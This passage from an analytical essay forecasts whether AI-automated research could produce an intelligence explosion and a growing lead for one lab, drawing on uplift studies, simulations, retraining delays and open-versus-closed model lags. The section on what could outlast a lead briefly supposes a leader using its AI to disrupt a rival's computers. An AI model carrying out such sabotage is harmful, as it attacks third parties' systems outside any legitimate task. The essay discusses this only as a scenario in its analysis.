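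Davidson slightly raised his estimate of r, which measures the third link, from research effort to better models. He argues that people who doubt that AI caused the acceleration should raise their estimates more, because if progress doubled without much more research effort, the returns to that effort must be higher than they seemed. This reasoning doesn't apply if a lab's hiring or experimental compute sped up significantly. Tadepalli suspects that this happened, and if so, METR's result is much weaker evidence about r. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way".

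Dividing the growth rates of the past year wouldn't resolve this, because METR's finding is that growth wasn't steady.

### A randomised pilot

Survey respondents have to compare their work with how they imagine it would go without AI. METR used to measure the difference directly, by having software developers do some tasks with AI and others without. With tools from early 2025, AI made experienced developers 20% slower. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why a second experiment gave unreliable results. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably biased the measured benefit downwards. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

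METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the first problem by giving everyone an AI model. It randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model (training it further on new examples) run as fast as possible. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so the better model made them about 1.8 times as fast.

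The pilot is close to the experiment that Cunningham and colleagues ask for, because it measures the gain from a more capable model instead of the gain from having AI at all. At 15% per point, a 1.8-fold gain corresponds to about four index points, so the pilot passes the test on this task only if Fable 5 is less than four points above Opus 4.6. Four points is about seven weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace, and the two models belong to different generations, so the difference is probably larger and the pilot probably fails.

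The task also suits AI unusually well. A script's running time is easy to measure, so an agent can try many changes without asking anyone whether they helped. It is much harder to check whether a research question was worth pursuing. The clock also counted only active human time, so participants could have gained from agents that kept working while the participants did something else. The result is best read as a successful test of a method that labs could use with each new model. Repeating the test over several generations, on tasks closer to real research, would show whether the gain per point is rising.

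### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra argues that METR's doubled pace implies a much larger effect on researchers, and that superintelligence could follow within a year if the acceleration compounds.

- A model's capabilities depend on both algorithms and training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for causes other than AI.
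- Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental compute grows no faster than before, labour must increase by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
- Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the gain has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months, Cotra puts the necessary gain at about tenfold.

A tenfold gain here means that each researcher does ten days' work in one day. Cotra rightly distinguishes this from having ten times as many researchers. The estimate is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

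The second step depends on the assumption that Tadepalli questions. Under Greenblatt's exponents, making algorithms improve three times as fast takes about seven times as much labour if research compute stays on its old path, but only three times as much if the lab also triples its research compute. METR's public figures are compatible with either case.

Even a tenfold gain doesn't imply that the acceleration will compound. The table compares the reported gains with the 15% threshold. The last two rows are calculated as if the whole gain came during the past year, over 29 index points, an assumption that favours Cotra's case.

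| Estimate | Labour gain | Index points | Gain per point, labour | Gain per point if labour is half of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey used by Cunningham and colleagues | 4-fold | 16 | 9% | 4% |
| Cotra's estimate | 10-fold | 29 | 8% | 4% |
| Staff reports cited by Cotra | 12-fold | 29 | 9% | 4% |

At 4% per point, r would have to be nearly four for the feedback to exceed one, which is higher than most historical estimates.

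This result depends heavily on timing. Lifland and colleagues consider a scenario in which AI had sped up progress only 1.2-fold by May 2026 and 1.7-fold by November. If the entire tenfold gain came in the last six months, over about fifteen points, each point added 17% to labour and 8% to research. An r of about two would then be enough, within the range of published estimates. Cotra's "naive" extrapolation is therefore possible, but it requires both a recent surge in what each new model adds to research and fairly high returns to that research, and METR's public evidence shows neither.

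Lifland and colleagues use the same report to get a wide range of dates for when AI will be able to replace a company's researchers. Their fullest model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives a median of February 2027. A simple extrapolation of staff-reported productivity gains gives mid-2028. Neither estimate shows whether progress would keep accelerating after that.

### Naam's objection

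Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, argued in September 2026 that an intelligence explosion is not imminent, as Smith recounts in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared the length of research tasks that AI completes inside two other labs, OpenAI and Google, with the lengths that benchmarks predict. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the benchmark predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The forecast *AI 2027* was off by a factor of more than 100 for both.

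This is strong evidence against treating benchmark results as a direct measure of research ability, and it fits METR's finding that AI could not yet make major contributions to model training alone. It doesn't contradict the doubled pace at Anthropic, because people can divide a months-long project into hour-long tasks, give those to AI and still finish much sooner. Naam's figures describe how much AI can do alone, while METR's describe how quickly people and AI make progress together.

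The 33-fold discrepancy also matters less than its size suggests. If horizons on real work double every 131 days, as they have on METR's benchmark, it amounts to five doublings, or a delay of a little under two years. A constant factor changes when AI can take over the research but does not affect r.

Slower growth would be a bigger problem for an explosion, and Naam reports that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. In Tadepalli's two-condition model, such slow growth lowers the capability returns because people are still needed for long projects. At the model's baseline, those returns fall below one if the horizon on real research takes more than about fifteen months to double. Four months of data from one company are not enough to tell whether doubling takes that long.

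## How long could a lead keep growing before delays and limits stop it?

If r stayed constant at a value above one, a head start would compound forever. But software can only become so efficient, and each round of improvement takes time. Cunningham and colleagues think the returns will probably change as AI improves, so that progress accelerates for a while and then slows. They call this a growth spurt. A lead that grows during a spurt can shrink afterwards.

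### Returns that fall as software nears its limits

The law of motion can't produce a ceiling by itself. As Ord points out, its diminishing returns work the same way at every scale, so they slow progress without ever stopping it. Forethought's August 2025 study, by Davidson and Houlden, therefore adds a limit. Their model starts when AI takes over all the research at one company. It holds computing power fixed and follows the software one doubling at a time:

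next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p · (1/r − 1))

next r = last r − r₀/N

Here p is the effect of extra research labour on the pace of progress, r₀ is the starting value of r, and N is the number of doublings left before software reaches its effective limit, where r is zero and no further progress is possible.

Acceleration ends much earlier, when r falls below one. Under this rule, that happens after a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the distance to the limit, where r₀ is the starting value of r. Acceleration lasts for a sixth of the distance if r starts at 1.2 and 58% if it starts at 2.4.

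Davidson and Houlden draw the four inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Remaining efficiency gains, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

They measure the results in years of overall AI progress at recent rates, and attribute half of that progress to software and half to computing power. Making three years of progress in one year with fixed hardware therefore takes six years' worth of software improvements.

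In the simulation, the probability of at least three years of progress within one year is about 60%, and the probability of at least ten is about 20%. For the same amounts of progress within four months, the probabilities are about 40% and 10%. Davidson and Houlden conclude that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as before and might be more than ten times as fast, but that thirty times as fast would require a major change in how AI works.

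Most of this speed comes from the initial jump. With the middle values, the model gives a little over four years of progress in the first year. If the pace had stayed at eight times the old one, the total would have been exactly four. The feedback makes progress at most about 30% faster than it was just after automation, before falling returns slow it down. A forecast of several years' progress in one year therefore depends mostly on the immediate effect of automation and only partly on r.

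### Which inputs are guesses

All four inputs rely on judgement, the distance to the limits most of all. Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes the equivalent of 10^24 arithmetic operations. They assume that the first AI able to automate AI research will take 10^28 operations to train, which leaves four factors of ten before training is as efficient as human learning. They allow for a range of two to six factors of ten.

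Davidson and Houlden then estimate how far human learning is from the best possible. People see little data for the size of their brains, and correcting that might reduce the computing power needed by a factor of 10 to 100,000. Better teaching material might reduce it by a factor of 3 to 300, and freedom from the brain's physical constraints by a factor of 3 to 100. These are three of seven items. Multiplied together, the low figures for all seven give about four orders of magnitude, and the high figures about fourteen. Davidson and Houlden lower the fourteen to ten because the high end seems extreme and some items may overlap.

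Even the low end of the total, a millionfold improvement, is far larger than the 700-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 between 2019 and 2026. A millionfold improvement may still be possible, but nobody has seen one that large for any fixed level of performance.

The initial speed-up has somewhat better support. The study assumes that each human researcher is replaced by thirty AI systems that are equally capable and think thirty times as fast. Five AI researchers were surveyed about this scenario, and their answers imply that software progress would become 10 or 28 times as fast, depending on the wording of the question. A simple production function gives a figure of 15 times. Davidson and Houlden deliberately chose a lower figure, 8 times, as their middle value.

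They also assume that r falls steadily, which they say could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse while software is still far from its limits, or hold up until it is within a factor of ten of them. For a leading lab, this matters as much as where the limits are, because its lead compounds only while r stays above one.

Progress could also stop well short of the ultimate limits. Ord lists several earlier stopping points, including the limits of neural networks, the limits of silicon chips, and gaps in the available training data. Developers now improve their data partly by paying experts for good examples, but humans can't provide examples of work beyond human ability. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts that this lack of examples will slow progress without halting it, because reinforcement learning already produces data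 that is better than human quality.

### How long each round takes

Before a new idea can speed up research, somebody has to test it, build it into a model and put that model to work. Ord calls the time this loop takes the *generation time*. It can be seconds for changes to the software tools around a model, months for a better way of training one, and decades for a successor to the lithography machines that make today's chips. The quick loops improve only a small part of the system, so Ord expects them to stop producing gains soon if nothing else changes.

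The simple equation can reach infinity in a finite time because it has no generation time, so every tiny improvement speeds up research immediately. Suppose instead that the first round of improvement takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many rounds then fit into two years, so growth can still reach infinity. But if every round takes at least a week, at most 104 rounds fit into two years. The gain from each round may be large but is finite, so the total is finite too.

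Ord proves that growth in discrete rounds reaches a vertical asymptote only if the rounds shorten fast enough that their total length is finite and capability grows without bound over the rounds. If the rounds don't shorten fast enough, bigger gains per round can't make up for it. Since rounds that take almost no time seem very unlikely, Ord considers a vertical asymptote less likely than recent economic models suggest. Growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity becomes the normal case.

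Without a ceiling on software efficiency, a lead can keep compounding even with a delay. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed delay to the law of motion, so that the number and quality of AI researchers depend on the software of some months ago, while the difficulty of new ideas depends on today's software. With r at 1.386 and no delay, efficiency in the model becomes infinite in less than seventeen months. With a three-month delay it never does, but in the long run its logarithm still doubles every 6.4 months. Software that has improved 100-fold will have improved 10,000-fold 6.4 months later, and 100-million-fold after another 6.4. During that second interval, the leader's advantage over a follower 6.4 months behind would grow from 100-fold to 10,000-fold.

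They do restrict how quickly those gaps open. Burtsev's measure of feedback, written R_AI here, is the most by which a small gain can be multiplied in one trip round the loop. If the trip takes a time τ, a gain growing at rate g is e^(gτ) times as large when it ends, so

g < ln(R_AI) / τ

If R_AI = 1.2 and τ is half a year, the delay in Burtsev's main scenarios, the limit is 0.182/0.5 = 0.36 a year. A small gain then grows by at most 44% a year and takes at least 1.9 years to double. A 10% lead in efficiency could become a lead of at most about 15% in a year. If the lab cut the delay to one month, the same gain could grow almost ninefold in a year. More staff or chips bring growth closer to the limit, but they can't raise the limit unless they also shorten the delay or strengthen the feedback.

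Burtsev derives this for small gains, and Li and colleagues find the same long-run rate for large ones, with r in place of R_AI. Both models assume a fixed delay, so their agreement isn't independent evidence about AI. It does show that how fast a lead can compound depends about as much on the length of a development cycle as on r. Ord suggests that governments might require leading labs to report their generation times, which would be easier to measure than r.

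Trammell describes a related limit on how much research can usefully happen at once. A robot factory that hires any number of extra engineers won't double its productivity within ten minutes, because the engineers must find, install and test improvements in sequence. Better tools for dividing and coordinating work can raise this limit. If these tools improve as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual result holds. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the software, acceleration is slower. If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation speeds up progress without making it accelerate, even when r is above one. Nobody has measured which case applies to AI research.

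### Retraining a model from scratch

Training may be the longest unavoidable step. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts a leading model's training run at about three months. If software improves tenfold during a run, the lab gets little benefit until it trains another model.

A lab can deal with this by using some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. A method that needs half the computing power can train an equally good model on the same chips in half the time. If software would otherwise have to double five times before the pace of progress doubled, retraining raises that to six, with the extra doubling used entirely to speed up training. Acceleration then takes about 20% longer. If one doubling would have been enough, the lab now needs two, so retraining slows the fastest scenarios most.

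This calculation assumes that the lab has already been shortening its training runs. If automation comes suddenly, while runs still take 100 days, the delay is much greater. In one version of Forethought's spreadsheet model, software would reach infinity in 5 months without retraining and 16 months with it. If the first run takes 30 days, the time with retraining falls from 16 months to 10. Part of the slowdown arises because, in the model with retraining, half the computing power goes to training, which leaves only half for research.

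A lab could also put off retraining by fine-tuning its existing model, giving it better tools or making it cheaper to run, until those gains run out.

When Davidson and Houlden add retraining to their simulation, the forecasts barely change, but the simulation assumes that training can become as short as the pace of progress requires. Trammell points out that some calculations have to wait for earlier ones, which suggests that training can't keep getting shorter indefinitely. If a training run couldn't take less than two weeks, for example, each cycle of the main loop would take at least that long, even if chips and ideas were plentiful.

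### A lead that peaks and then shrinks

The time lag between identical labs stays constant even when r falls. If two such labs are six months apart, the efficiency ratio between them therefore always equals the factor by which the leader has improved over the past six months.

Suppose efficiency doubles every nine months while people do the research, and that after automation each lab doubles its efficiency ten times, a gain of about 1,000-fold, before reaching a limit. The table compares a three-month burst with two bursts that each last two years. All doublings take equally long in the first two-year burst, while in the second each takes 71% as long as the one before, as it would with r = 2 and λ = 1.

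| Months after the leader automates | 3-month burst | 24-month burst, steady | 24-month burst, accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1,290 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 1,024 | 5.7 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 1 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| 24 | 1 | 5.7 | 77 |
| 27 | 1 | 2.4 | 24 |
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the burst is shorter than the time lag, the leader finishes it before the follower begins and has the whole 1,000-fold gain to itself for three months. The follower then goes through the same burst and catches up nine months after the leader automated.

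When the burst lasts longer than the lag, the follower starts its own burst before the leader's ends. In the steady case, the leader never gets more than 5.7 times ahead, although both labs eventually improve as much as in the short burst. Acceleration raises the peak lead to 77 times, because the leader makes more than six of its ten doublings in the last six months. That peak depends on an abrupt ceiling. If returns fell gradually, as Davidson and Houlden assume, the leader would slow down before reaching the ceiling and the peak would be lower.

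Retraining can therefore greatly affect the size of a lead. In the Forethought example, it lengthens the burst from 5 months to 16, so the burst far outlasts a six-month lag instead of ending within it.

With its middle values, Davidson and Houlden's own model also produces a lead that peaks. If two labs follow that path six months apart, the leader's software starts ahead by about three months of overall AI progress. The lead peaks at about two and a half years of progress, a little over seven months after the leader automates. It is still nearly two years at the end of the first year, but only about six months at the end of the second. At recent rates, two and a half years of progress is equivalent to about 300 times as much training compute.

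In Ord's preferred picture, the lead would plateau. Generation times fall to a minimum, growth becomes a fast exponential, and much later it levels off at a ceiling. If efficiency doubled every month during the exponential phase, a lab six months ahead would remain 64 times as efficient as its follower until it approached the ceiling.

Burtsev finds that a brief period of self-amplification can give an AI system a lasting lead over the path it would have followed without feedback. In one simulation, the feedback is strong enough to amplify gains only for a while, yet AI reaches a threshold for broad competence after 12.9 years instead of 24. A lab would keep this lead over a rival that never automated its research, but not over one that went through the same period six months later.

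### What could outlast the peak

An advantage in inputs such as chips still matters after both labs reach the same ceiling, so a leader could use its temporary lead to acquire more chips. In the three-month burst, it has only about half a year between automating and its rival beginning to catch up. That is enough time to sign contracts for chips, and perhaps to buy a company that already owns some, but not to build a chip factory. In the steady two-year burst, the leader has more time, but its advantage is much smaller, which makes it harder to earn the money for chips.

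Better software could also help a leader find a new way of building AI. Burtsev notes that a breakthrough can raise the ceiling and start another period of self-amplification, so progress may come in several bursts. A leader with 1,000 times the follower's efficiency would be well placed to make such a breakthrough first. If it did so within three months of reaching the old ceiling, its second burst would begin before the follower's first. But the follower could still repeat both bursts six months late, so the lead would last longer but would not be permanent.

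Slowing the rival would have a more lasting effect, because it would change the time lag. The leader might use its AI to disrupt the rival's computers, or persuade a government to restrict its access to chips. In the steady two-year burst, lengthening the lag from six months to twelve would raise the largest efficiency ratio between the labs from 5.7 to 32. The gap would still close once both labs reached the ceiling, but the leader would have twice as long to use it.

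The leader could instead use its lead to proceed more cautiously. Davidson and Houlden assume in their forecasts that nobody pauses to understand a new system, test its safety or assess the legal risks. If the leader paused for three months in the middle of the steady burst, the lag would fall to three months and the ratio would fall from 5.7 to 2.4. If it paused for three months after a three-month burst, it would lose no efficiency gains, because its software would already have reached the ceiling, and it would still finish its tests before the follower's burst began.

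## Do actual gaps between labs widen, and what stops a follower from catching up?

Between 2024 and late 2026, no AI lab built a lead that kept growing. The leading closed labs repeatedly overtook one another, and on most measures the best open-weight models stayed about two to six months behind them. This is weak evidence of what will happen once AI systems do all the research, since people still directed most of it. But it suggests that followers gain a great deal from a leader's work, an effect the two-lab model leaves out.

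### Open-weight models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days before each open-weight model's release a publicly available closed model first matched its score. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. These figures show no clear trend.

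A model's lag is smallest on the day it comes out. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed. It scored 337 on the index Raschka chose, against 368 for the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

Epoch AI's averages suggest that the gap has widened slightly. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were three months and about 7 points behind on its Capabilities Index. For early 2026, it found a lag of four months and 8 points. But the index scores have changed in the meantime. Epoch AI compared the earlier 7-point gap to the one between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and by 2026 its table showed those two models less than 3 points apart.

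The four-month lag is no more certain. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, more than twice as long. Part of the discrepancy probably arises because closed models improve in jumps. The first closed model to match an open model usually beats it comfortably, so measuring the lag from that closed model's release makes it look short.

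The choice of test matters even more. scaling01 (2026) calculated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on one popular index and about five months behind on Epoch AI's. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found open models 8–10 months behind on tests with private questions, but only 4–6 months behind on public ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

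Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag in cybersecurity than Epoch AI's general average. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, finds that the lag has shrunk to 4 to 7 months for recent models, from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Estimates from different methods vary too much to show whether the overall gap has grown or shrunk by a month or two.

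### The leading closed labs

The closed labs are a better test of compounding because their computing power is more similar. According to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, the record on the Capabilities Index has passed from one lab to another 12 times since March 2023, or about once every three and a half months.

People who compare models' answers also see little difference between the leaders. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives ratings from Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. In March 2026, Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. The scale works like chess ratings, so the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means Anthropic's model would win about 53% of its comparisons with OpenAI's.

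A lab that has fallen behind can recover with one release. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October 2026, up from 157 for a smaller Google model in early September. That was three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which shared the lead at 169. Within a month, Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

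That put Anthropic five points above October's leading score, equivalent to slightly more than one doubling of efficiency at 4.5 points per doubling. But one release doesn't establish a trend, and the scores are imprecise. For example, Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 155 to 166.

If leads compounded strongly between labs with similar resources, the same lab would stay in front. Twelve changes of leader are therefore decent evidence that leads didn't compound between 2023 and 2026. But the theory predicts compounding only once AI does most of the research, and AI did very little of it for most of this period.

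### How a constant lag can hide a growing gap

How far behind a follower is after a given number of months depends on how fast the leader improves. According to Epoch AI, the best index score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The table shows how many points a four-month lag amounts to at each rate, and at dprkay's figure of 29 points a year for Anthropic's roughly comparable internal index.

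| Leader's progress, points a year | Gap after a four-month lag, points | Equivalent efficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 14 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| 29 | 9.7 | 4.4 |

If a follower had stayed exactly four months behind, its disadvantage in points would have grown almost fivefold, but that growth need not have come from AI improving itself. The increase from 6 to 14 points came with a new way of training models, which other labs soon adopted. A single increase of this kind is not evidence that r is above one.

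Task lengths show a similar pattern. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), open models are 4.4 months behind on METR's tasks, so the best closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. But the length that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That is a long extrapolation from a short record, but it is evidence against a compounding lead.

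### What labs keep to themselves

All these comparisons use released models, but a lab does its research with its best model, which may be unreleased. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. According to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept o1 secret for ten months. A lab that matched GPT-4 three months after its release could therefore have been about ten months behind OpenAI.

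Redwood Research thinks that competition has since pushed companies to release models soon after finishing them. Events in 2026 suggest that this trend can reverse. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview by February 24, according to scaling01, six weeks before the company announced it, and even then Anthropic gave it only to selected users. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported staff concerns about models that the two companies had not released.

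Changes in release policy can therefore distort the trend. If leading labs start holding models back for longer, followers will appear to catch up even if the real gap is growing. scaling01 suspects that this explains much of Kimi K3's apparent success. It may also explain a contrast in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In May 2026, Dario Amodei said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, but ten weeks later Kimi K3 rivalled the best released American models on key benchmarks. Both could be true, since the benchmarks tested other abilities and the comparison left out unreleased models.

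### Doing research with the leader's model

The two-lab model assumes that labs share nothing, but when a lab sells access to its AI, its rivals can buy it too. Parker Whitfill, who worked on the estimates of compute bottlenecks, has argued that this undermines the idea of a self-reinforcing lead. If OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7 and GPT-7 to build GPT-8, a follower can then use GPT-8 to build its own GPT-9 without having paid for the earlier steps.

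The law of motion supports this if the follower can use the leader's latest model as cheaply as the leader can. With the same number of chips, it then does as much research as the leader, and its growth rate is

growth rate of A_F = θ · (chips · A_L)^λ · A_F^(−β)

The follower's growth rate differs from the leader's only in the last factor. Because its software is less advanced, the follower still has easier improvements to find, so its efficiency grows faster. The efficiency ratio therefore shrinks for any value of r, as long as β is above zero.

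The table returns to the example with r = 2 and λ = 1, in which the leader starts with twice the follower's efficiency.

| AI that does the follower's research | Ratio at the start | After one year | After 1.3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 2 | 5.8 | 38 |
| The leader's, three months late | 2 | 3.0 | 11 |
| The leader's, without delay | 2 | 1.2 | 1.05 |

Immediate access removes almost the whole lead, even though r is well above one. With a three-month delay, the ratio still grows, but much more slowly. The follower's time lag shrinks from seven months to a little over three, because the follower can never be much further behind than the latest model it can use.

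A leader can prevent this by keeping its best models for internal use, selling only weaker or more specialised ones, or limiting how much customers can use them. But delaying a release helps only when progress is fast. At 14 index points a year, a three-month-old model is 3.5 points behind the newest, so a follower would lose little by using it.

Regulation could have the opposite effect. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes requiring labs to offer a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Patel wants to make AI safer, but the rule could also let followers start doing research with the leader's best model before the leader does.

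### Training on the leader's outputs and copying its methods

A follower can also train its model on a better model's answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether this and other methods let labs with little computing power compete with labs that have ten times as much. It roughly estimates that training on a rival's outputs can cut the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Only about 4 billion tokens (pieces of words) are enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's ability to another model, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

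Methods spread between labs too. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of o1. Epoch AI doubts that such copying makes up for a tenfold shortage of compute, because the follower still needs time to find out what works and perhaps three more months to train a model. Leading labs can also copy their followers, especially when the followers publish their models.

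These caveats are fair, but the observed lags suggest that followers learn a lot from leaders. Under steady growth, the law of motion implies that a lab that learns nothing from others reaches a given level of efficiency only once its research input matches what the leader's was at that level. If inputs grow by 1.15 log points a year, as in Ho and Whitfill's figures, a lab with a tenth of the leader's input would be two years behind. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (which makes the GLM models) combined, yet Zhipu's models trail by months. A smaller gap in staff than in compute and some tuning to benchmarks may explain part of the difference between the predicted and actual lags, but copying is the most likely explanation for most of it.

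Withholding a model doesn't necessarily stop followers. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it could build complete cyberattacks by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind about five months after Mythos Preview was announced. GLM-5.3 had not quite caught up, scoring 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index against 165 for Mythos Preview.

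### Can leaks keep pace with automated research?

Davidson finds copying the strongest objection to a compounding lead. In Forethought's study of countries, he points out that OpenAI made systems like o1 much easier to build just by announcing it with a graph showing that it did better when it had more time to think. Rivals can also learn from a model's outputs, hire spies or take apart a physical product. To stop all this, a government would have to block sales that its own companies were competing to make.

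Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied that leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If automated research makes a leader progress a hundred times as fast, people elsewhere still need months to work out how a new product was made, and by then it is obsolete. He also expects fewer leaks, because few people would know the secrets and a lab could control its AI systems more easily than a large human staff.

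Davidson asked why AI should speed up invention more than copying, since a copier has the same task with extra clues. He was assuming that both sides had similar AI, while Kokotajlo was assuming that only the leader had it. Davidson then estimated that, in an intelligence explosion as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, who think four times as fast and are much smarter. He accepted that copying could plausibly be too slow in that case.

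Their disagreement therefore depends largely on whether followers can use AI nearly as good as the leader's. If several leading labs compete for customers, followers can probably buy access to such AI. A single lab with a monopoly could refuse to sell access to its AI, or forbid anyone to use it to copy the lab's products.

Kokotajlo's argument is strong while the fast progress lasts, but progress at a hundred times the normal pace can't last long. Software efficiency, which now doubles every nine months, would double in under three days. At that rate, the remaining gains, eleven factors of ten by Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate, would run out in about 100 days. A leak that took six months would arrive after the leader had stopped improving, so the follower could catch up, but by then the leader would have had months to use its advantage.

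Two formal models include the spread of advances between rivals, and neither implies that leads always grow. Burtsev finds that a group of labs can cross the threshold for self-amplifying progress together even if none would cross it alone, because one lab's improvement helps the others and some of the benefit returns. A leader that cut itself off could lose the outside help that kept its own progress accelerating. In Sytsma's RAND model, early leads fade or compound depending on the feedback, and the forces that erode them include the spread of technology and delays in building up capital. Sytsma recommends tracking the strength of the feedback, through measures such as hardware investment and the pace of AI deployment, as well as the capabilities of the latest models.

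### What would count as evidence of compounding

The table shows what each explanation predicts for a follower's lag and for its gap in index points. Index points track the logarithm of the efficiency ratio.

| Explanation | Lag in months | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Head start, r above one, no copying | constant | grows |
| Head start, r below one, no copying | constant | shrinks |
| Leader has more compute, no copying | grows | grows, but levels off if r is below one |
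| Follower copies after a fixed delay | settles near the delay | rises and falls with the leader's pace |

When progress is accelerating, the first and last rows both show a steady lag and a growing gap in points, and the open-weight record fits both. Open-weight labs have far less compute than the leaders, so their short lag is probably better evidence of how fast they copy than of r.

Comparing the calendar lag with the catch-up time (how long the leader could stand still and remain ahead) can help distinguish the explanations, because only a pure head start makes them equal. Most published figures give only the calendar lag, but scaling01 estimated both. Kimi K3 was about five months behind by the calendar, while on past trends Moonshot and Zhipu would need eight to nine months to match Mythos Preview. If that forecast is right, they are falling further behind in months as well as in points,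 as the third row predicts. But the forecast depends heavily on one unusually good model, and GLM-5.3's progress in cybersecurity suggests it may be too pessimistic.

The clearest evidence for compounding would be one leading lab pulling further ahead of others with similar amounts of research compute, even though its inputs grew no faster than theirs. The gap would have to widen in index points, on private tests, over several generations of models. In the example with r = 2, it grows from 4.5 to 11 points in a year, which should be visible despite the noise. If the leader kept changing while AI did more and more of the research, that would be strong evidence against compounding.

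If leading labs withheld their best models for a long period and followers then fell more months behind, access to those models had probably been keeping the gap smaller. To check this, outsiders would need to know when each model finished training and how much compute went into research, and labs rarely publish either.
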